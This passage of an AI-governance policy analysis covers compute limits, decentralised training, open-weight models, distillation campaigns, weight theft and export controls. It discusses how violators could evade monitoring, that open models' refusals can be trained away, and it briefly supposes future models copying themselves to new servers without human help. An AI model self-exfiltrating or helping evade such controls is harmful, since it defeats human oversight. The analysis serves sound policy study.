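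The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are mixed. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private company. Whether this doctrine, known as "born secret", violates the First Amendment's protection of speech is still unsettled. The government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information had appeared elsewhere. American arms-export rules restricted strong encryption until 1996, but the methods spread anyway. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, instead paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

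AI research is harder to contain than weapons design because millions of people already know the basics and much of the work happens on ordinary computers. A ban would also reach well beyond laboratories, since a lecturer who taught a banned training method would break the rules and officials would track where former researchers worked.

The draft concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse these powers. It argues that the alternative concentrates power more, since whoever builds an aligned superintelligence first could end up with unrivalled power, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon, but if it is fifty years away, or never comes, the ban would restrict freedom a great deal and protect against very little. Narrow definitions and outside oversight would reduce this loss of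 freedom, but narrow definitions would also leave more room for research just outside them.

Verification would be harder for research than for chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a big secret programme with many researchers and chips, but they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and common hardware. Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state with a classified AI programme may turn inspectors away. A state without one would still have the problem of proving that to its rivals. Secretly recruiting many of the top researchers would be difficult, though, because there are so few of them and their colleagues would notice that they had gone.

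Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government cannot make people forget a published method, though it can seize chips years after a treaty takes effect. Each year before a ban begins therefore permanently lowers C by a factor of g.

### AI systems that do research

Watching a few thousand people works only while people do the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and their own figures suggest they are making progress. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

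OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These are the companies' own measurements, and both companies benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people supervised that work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The figures also don't show how much faster training methods are improving as a result. Still, the change from under 1% to 26% took six months, which is less time than it would take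 to negotiate a treaty.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total capacity for intellectual work, including research, is growing about 25-fold a year as models improve and companies can run more copies of them. For the coming decade, it considers cases in which algorithms improve 2-fold or 8-fold a year. Against a developer with 16 hidden H100s, the limit would last 11 years in the slower case and 3.7 years in the faster one. If algorithms improved 100,000-fold in a year, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives about a 15% chance, the limit would last eight months.

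Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and Ho expects this to hold them back. But Barnett's study of the 36 innovations found that about half would have been possible on eight H100s, which makes that limit less reassuring. A violator could run a research model on part of a small hidden cluster and test the model's ideas on the rest, without recruiting anyone whose absence would be noticed.

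This is also a problem for MIRI's plan to let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable enough for their research to contribute much to superintelligence, but they expected monitoring of AI use to get harder the longer development continued. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially speed up the development of a catastrophically harmful one. If the models of late 2026 or 2027 meet that description, a treaty would have to control who runs them as well as who trains new ones, and a few chips are enough to run one.

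## Training across many small sites

Hidden chips threaten a training limit only if a violator can use them together. Until recently, that meant putting them in one building, where inspectors have the best chance of finding them. Decentralised training would relax this requirement by spreading one training run across machines at many sites joined by ordinary internet links. In the formula for hidden compute, this raises N, the number of hidden chips a violator can use in a single run, but lowers u, the fraction of their speed that goes into useful work.

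### Why distance slows training

In ordinary training, no chip starts the next step until all the chips have exchanged results and have the new weights. This happens several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI-policy news site Transformer. One slow or broken chip therefore holds up all the others. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on decentralised training.

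Slow links make the waiting far worse. If every site sends and receives a full set of changes to the weights at each step, then

time per step = 2 × number of weights × bits per weight ÷ speed of the link

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home internet connections. At 32 bits per weight and 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, each training step would take about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 steps, so it would have taken roughly 5,000 years, compared with about eight weeks on DeepSeek's own cluster.

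### Letting sites work alone

The usual remedy is to communicate less often. Google DeepMind's method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), gives each site a full copy of the model and its own portion of the data. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, often dozens or hundreds. The sites then compare their copies with the version they all started from:

change = average over all sites of (old shared weights − the site's new weights)

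new shared weights = old shared weights − α × change

The number α sets how far the shared model moves. DeepMind's version also carries over part of the previous rounds' changes, which works much better than plain averaging. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that eight sites training this way did as well as eight training in lockstep while exchanging 500 times less data.

Sites can also shrink their updates by rounding each number to a few bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*. Their sites sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which made each update about 146 times smaller than a full update at 32 bits per number.

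Google has since removed most of the waiting. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central server merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, while the others keep training. A site that breaks down drops out and catches up later. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, but physically used only thousands. With the simulated chips split into eight independent groups, 88% of computing time went into useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training with automatic recovery.

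In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reported that Google had also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same kind of connection. These links are much faster than a home connection, but data centres can get them without building a new network.

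### Losses in efficiency and memory

When sites train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and combining the copies wastes some of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, based on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site.

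If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, it could make up for a sixfold loss in about 1.6 years.

The figure for 10,000 sites is extrapolated from very few sites. The loss might also be smaller for larger models, since Google's researchers found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, though they checked this only up to 9 billion weights. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the study behind Epoch AI's estimate tested models with 4 and 10 billion weights and only simulated runs as large as DeepSeek-V3.

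Memory is a harder limit for small sites. Under DiLoCo, each site has to hold the whole model and the extra numbers training keeps for each weight. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents by the score used in American export rules, so MIRI's draft treaty would have required every participant to register.

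Pluralis Research, a startup, avoids this by splitting the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers. The machines must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, though Pluralis has compressed these up to 100-fold. It has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, which is small by current standards.

### Why post-training spreads more easily

Much of today's post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, which machines can do separately. Each machine needs a copy of the model, but it only has to send back text. The copy can be a few updates out of date, so the machines don't have to wait for the latest weights.

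Prime Intellect, an American startup, used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 machines wrote answers for a model with 32 billion weights, using four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the weights. According to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, although the cause may be reinforcement learning in general rather than the scattered machines.

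This is awkward for a rule that limits training but permits inference. MIRI's draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, and an inspector would have to decide whether machines that only generate answers count towards that limit.

Prime Intellect itself has moved towards central facilities. It trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, conventionally, and by October 2026 it was offering customers training on GPUs it managed, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, a profile for investors.

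### The largest public runs

When Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B in March 2026, it was the largest reported pre-training run over the open internet. The model has 72.7 billion weights and took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in ordinary clusters. Compute is the usual approximation, 6 × weights × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

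| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research), first run | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 (LLM360) | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
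| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B scored lower than both cluster-trained models on four of the seven tests and higher than K2 on the other three. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data could explain much of this. Still, the result suggests that a model of this size can be trained over the internet without ending up much worse. The comparison models are also old, since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023.

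The run was open to anyone with suitable hardware. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 in each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. A checking system tested contributions on small samples of data, discarded the poor contributions and rewarded participants through a blockchain. The organisers had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer people took part than planned.

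Google's published experiments are smaller. Of those with both a reported model size and amount of data, the largest trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the same approximation.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralised training runs. DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much as Covenant-72B, a decentralised run. But Covenant-72B used nearly half the compute at which MIRI's proposed ban would apply, and almost 50 times the level at which its proposed monitoring would begin.

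### Large firms and volunteers

Kryś and colleagues warn that people often confuse two uses of methods for training across many sites. In one, a single company links its own data centres. In the other, many owners pool their chips and no company controls all of them.

Companies link data centres mainly because electricity is scarce. The largest training runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Google's newest method for training across sites can also combine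 different generations of chips and use otherwise idle capacity.

Training across many small sites strengthens the companies that already lead, because they have the most chips to link and can adopt any useful method that a startup invents. Regulators could still see these companies' data centres, but they would have to add up each developer's computing across all its sites. Kryś and colleagues think export controls will remain useful, because scattered training still needs at least as much compute as ordinary training. But it could make scattered lots of smuggled chips more useful to a buyer who acquires them.

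Pooling chips across sites would spread the ability to train models more widely. Its backers want openly shared models that can compete with those of the largest companies, and Kryś and colleagues see less concentrated power as a possible benefit. The main obstacle is getting enough chips. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in this field had raised about $145 million, which would buy only a few thousand leading chips.

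### How far pooling can grow

Epoch AI thinks slow links between sites won't limit the size of training runs for some time. INTELLECT-1 used only the simplest techniques for reducing communication, and stronger compression would in theory allow a model eight times as large. A model that size should also train on about eight times as much data, so the run would use about 64 times as much compute, or nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the techniques lower model quality somewhat and that some may fail when developers combine them at scale.

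The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can keep growing that fast, because the networks would run out of chips. Covenant AI's network, the largest active one Epoch AI found, performs about 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, roughly 300 times less than a frontier data centre.

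Epoch AI based its lower estimate of how big a pool could become on Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, the project reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that this figure is only a rough guide because protein simulations and AI training use computers very differently. The higher estimate is based on Bitcoin, whose network has cost about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

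Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. It doesn't expect decentralised runs to reach the frontier this decade.

Even the lower estimate, though, is close to the compute used for GPT-4 and 20 times MIRI's limit, and methods have improved since GPT-4. But Folding@home grew so large by asking the public for help. A project secretly breaking a treaty could hardly do the same, and the treaty could ban projects that recruit openly, so a violator would have to buy or rent most of its chips.

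*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what it would cost to break a compute limit by training across many small sites, using hardware that falls outside the proposed registration rules. The hardware would cost under $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP and billions of dollars for one of 10^26. The estimates extrapolate far beyond the sizes anyone has tested, so the higher figure is especially uncertain. If they are roughly right, a low limit such as MIRI's is more vulnerable because many criminal groups could afford to break it, whereas a limit of 10^26 would mostly have to deter states and large companies. MIRI, where Rahman works, calls the costs unappealing but not prohibitive for those who badly want frontier AI.

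### Proposed responses

Barnett suggests limiting how much total memory a cluster can have without being monitored. Since each site normally holds the whole model, this would cap the size of the models that small sites could train together. The limit would work less well against methods that split the model across sites, such as Pluralis's, but those have so far produced only small models. Governments could also lower the 16-chip threshold for registration, but they would then have to inspect many more owners.

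Other measures could help detect the operation as a whole. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower programmes. A chip register is useful because spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of chips someone has to buy. More sites also mean more landlords, suppliers and technicians who might reveal the operation. Kryś and colleagues want cloud companies to check their customers and share information, because each company sees only its own part of a run. They think this work is moving too slowly.

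Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic between sites, but a capable violator might evade this. Intelligence agencies could also search directly for training projects spread across sites. MIRI's draft would also ban research into how to train models outside monitored facilities, although much of that research is already public.

As a last check, MIRI's draft would let the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion. A violator with more sites is more likely to be caught. For example, if inspectors had a 1% chance of finding any one site in a given year, independently of the others, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of a hundred.

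Finding one site would not end the run, since training methods like Google's continue when a site drops out. Inspectors would need to find evidence there that led them to the other sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a single inspection could provide that evidence. It also argues that all the measures together make it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret, though nobody has tested that claim.

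For now, openly pooled runs are easier to stop. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised. Covenant-72B's participants, for instance, exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so a government could have ordered Cloudflare to cut them off. Several startups are trying to remove such central points, which would leave nobody able to switch off the network.

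## Dangerous abilities without a large training run

Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of operations it takes, but a developer can skip most of them by starting from someone else's finished model. It can adapt an open-weight model, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal private weights. It can also get more ability from a model without changing the weights, by using more computing each time the model runs.

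Existing laws barely cover these methods. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's revoked executive order count training compute but not inference. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari found that none had an independent way to tell whether a developer had got around a threshold by copying or adapting another model.

### Building on open weights

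Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a large training run almost for free, and can then train the model a little further on their own data to add a skill or remove a restriction. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. MIRI's draft treaty would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, less than 2% of that. This post-training limit is the main control on such changes in the treaty drafts, though a small unregistered cluster could exceed it.

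The danger depends on how good the open models are. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag in October 2025 was three months.

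The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of the difference may be due to outside companies hosting open models badly during private tests. Developers of closed models also keep some models to themselves before release, so a comparison of release dates misses part of their lead.

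Open models also take relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI gives training compute for eight strong ones released between May 2025 and January 2026, and all took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, but Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute. MIRI's limit would have banned all eight runs, but none reached the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

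*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), directly compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and frontier models. The institute's researchers gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. They also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

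| Open model | Similar closed model, short tasks | Similar closed model, simulated network | Cost of one long attack run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

The same long run cost about $85 with either version of Opus. AISI concludes that the best open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none has active defenders. The researchers probably underestimated the open models slightly, because they did not tune them for the tests. AISI also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two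 closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Such models are also getting easier to run. Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Even so, an ability that only a few companies have today could be on home computers in a year or so, and those computers are far below the size at which any of the proposals would register chips.

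### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that offers a model only as an online service can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that the company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Other people can then copy the files, run them on private machines and train away the model's refusals. The safeguards on the open models AISI tested did little to hinder the researchers.

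Sharing weights with a small group is only a little safer. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. He also considers future models that could copy themselves to new servers without human help, and doubts that even shutting down the global internet would be sure to stop a dangerous one.

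Developers therefore have to test for safety before release and assume that some users will remove the safeguards. If they test only the version they plan to publish, they learn little about what people will be able to do with it.

Open release also has benefits, some of which depend on its being permanent. AISI lists several. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and pay only for computing, and no company can change or withdraw a model they depend on. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Will DePue could look for traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models only because their developers had published the weights. Open models also keep a handful of companies from controlling all the strong models.

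One country could do little alone about the release of open models. The highest-scoring open models in Epoch AI's table are Chinese, so an American ban would leave the best ones available. A ban tied to ability, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose for models as capable as an expert virologist, would preserve most of the benefits of open release as long as few models reached that level. As models improve, more would reach it, and the rule would gradually become a ban on competitive open models. AISI thinks no current method guarantees safety and suggests combining training measures, safeguards, audits and access controls.

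Judging models by ability would also cover systems far too small for any training limit. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes models that the Ukrainian military runs on small computers about 14 times less powerful than an H200. These models have millions of weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. Gupta and Reddie want governments to use regularly updated tests of what a system can do instead of assuming that danger rises with compute. Because their examples are narrow military tools, they are stronger evidence that compute is a poor general measure of danger than that AGI could be this small.

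### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which provides the scores needed for reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

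Distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch. If a developer collects 16 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 80 billion tokens, training a student model with 70 billion weights on them once takes about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual approximation. That is about a third of MIRI's limit on post-training and less than 1% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. The student must be pre-trained first, but the developer could start with an open-weight model that is already pre-trained.

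In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

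Later campaigns were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a further report in which Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, training a student of the same size on Alibaba's exchanges would take about three times the compute that MIRI's post-training limit allows. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September.

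American agencies support the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe distillation significantly shortens development and reduces the cost of training a frontier model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in these accusations because they compete with the accused firms, and Anthropic also supports export controls. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation, and no independent group has published account records or training data that would settle the question, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation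 in widespread use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters also concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because collecting a model's answers and training on them at scale takes advanced chips. This is partly right, since a company that wants to keep up needs a good student model for each new generation, and pre-training one takes many chips. But a single round of distillation takes few, and the teacher model's owner supplies the computing that produces the answers.

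Output monitoring is the more direct control. A provider can look for thousands of similar requests from linked accounts, check who its customers are and hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic told reporters that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. According to anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK, the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If so, monitoring keeps an ability from being copied only when every company that offers it is about equally strict.

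Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, in which case the provider sees only ordinary customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks.

Distillation usually breaks a provider's terms of service but is not in itself illegal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could use sanctions where covert campaigns amounted to intellectual property theft. That month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against such theft.

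### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities without training anything. The weights of the leading open models fit on a portable drive, and there is no reason to think closed ones are too large to steal. The owner still has its copy, so it may never notice the theft. This may be why there is much less public evidence about theft than about distillation.

Developers can reduce the risk of theft by vetting staff and giving fewer people and machines access to the weights. They can also limit how fast data leaves the building, since the text a model sends its users is tiny compared with its weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take 93 days to transfer. Barnett cites research showing that heavy compression makes theft easier. If it made the files ten times smaller, the transfer would take nine days. A speed limit gives guards time to notice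 a theft but doesn't stop a thief who can wait that long.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that security of this kind works better against criminals than against a superpower's spies. Under a treaty, the developer itself may also want to keep a secret copy of a banned model. Barnett observes that a developer could get weights out of protected hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Strict security at an American laboratory would therefore not prove to China that the laboratory had kept no copy.

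### More computing when the model runs

A finished model often does better if it reasons for longer, or if it tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts only help if the user can tell which one succeeded, which is easy when the task is breaking into a computer and much harder when the task is designing something nobody has built yet.

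Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 by using more computing at inference. The example shows why a training limit alone may not cap ability. The extra computing adds to the cost of every use, so this approach suits a few valuable tasks better than a service for millions of people. A hundred runs of GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network would cost about $4,600, while a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

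Barnett points out that if a dangerous ability needs a lot of inference, only large clusters could run it, and a treaty would already be monitoring those. But the same number of chips can do more inference every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and links between chips, so a register that counts only operations per second would understate what a hidden cluster could do.

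### Why inference is hard to watch

A frontier training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks for one customer. An inference provider handles huge numbers of short requests, many of them sent by programs, and a dangerous request can look much like an ordinary one. Logging queries also reveals far more about people's private lives than logging training runs.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer. Fifteen already have a commercial version, because providers meter use for billing, identify their customers, filter outputs and limit how much each account can do. A government could require these measures fairly soon, and they would help against ordinary users. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Methods for proving to an outsider which model produced an answer are less mature.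 Ansari expects sealed hardware to be ready for this in two or three years, and thinks purely mathematical proofs need much more research.

Rules for providers also don't apply to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Barnett says that if such a model were catastrophically dangerous, a treaty would have to detect forbidden uses or verify that chips ran only approved models, and cover every small cluster that could run it. He thinks this could be prohibitively difficult and that preventing the training of such models would be far easier. Since 16 H100s can hold a leading open model, MIRI's registration threshold would have to fall as soon as a dangerous one became public.

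## Denying chips to rivals or binding everyone

The Cold War left a long record of both approaches. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to deny arms and militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc, and soon applied it to China too. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Their officials met in Paris to set lists of restricted goods by unanimous agreement, and each government enforced the lists through its own customs service and courts.

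CoCom needed consent only from the countries that sold the technology, so it could start quickly and run for decades without a treaty. The countries it targeted gained nothing by complying. Soviet agencies bought goods through front companies, and Soviet engineers copied IBM's computers. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, firms from two member countries, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the members no longer agreed on whom to deny.

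The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is an unequal bargain. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They also get some assurance that their neighbours are not building a bomb, which is probably worth more to many of them than the technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and a member can leave on three months' notice.

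The NPT is only a partial model for a universal AI regime, because it let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft agreement would hold the United States and China to the same training limits as everyone else.

| | Denial (CoCom) | Unequal bargain (NPT) | Equal limits (MIRI's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep named rivals behind | Keep the number of nuclear powers small | Keep anyone from building superintelligence |
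| Who must cooperate | The suppliers | The suppliers and nearly all other states | The same, and the leaders must stop too |
| What states gain by complying | Nothing, for the targets | Peaceful technology, and restraint by their neighbours | Chips for permitted uses, and restraint by everyone |
| What ends it | The target's own production, or a split among suppliers | Secret programmes and withdrawals | Withdrawal by either leader, or training that needs few chips |

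The nearest thing to a new CoCom is Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to cooperate against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The signatories include Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, are not listed as signatories. The declaration is much looser than CoCom's agreed lists, and the most important restrictions still come from Washington.

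### The case for a lead

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that cheaper training made export controls more important. Investors and commentators were asking whether it had made them pointless, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Amodei reasoned that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a smarter model, because smarter models are so valuable. He therefore expected the best models to keep requiring more chips, and AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of them.

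Controls can work at that scale even if they leak. Amodei reasoned that a smuggler can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of various kinds. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful systems, at least for a while. He thought a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI.

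The first step of this argument has held up well, since spending on AI has kept rising, but the step about smuggling looks weaker than it did. Amodei thought the controls were never designed to stop the smuggling of a few tens of thousands of chips, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had leaked to China by the end of 2025. That is still short of millions, and the chips are divided among many buyers.

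Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, later argued in *2028* (2026) that if Chinese and American developers are level, companies will skip precautions to release models sooner, and governments will be afraid to regulate. It proposed tighter controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and expected safety talks with China to go best when that lead is large. It also cited evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

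Anthropic competes with these laboratories. A lead over China would give American companies room for caution, but they might not use it. They are also racing one another, and export controls do not address that race. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay a training run by at least six weeks, and he called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

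Amodei accepts much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinated limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. He insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to keep the controls on chips and chipmaking machines, which in his plan protect the lead time that domestic limits would use up.

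### The case against denial

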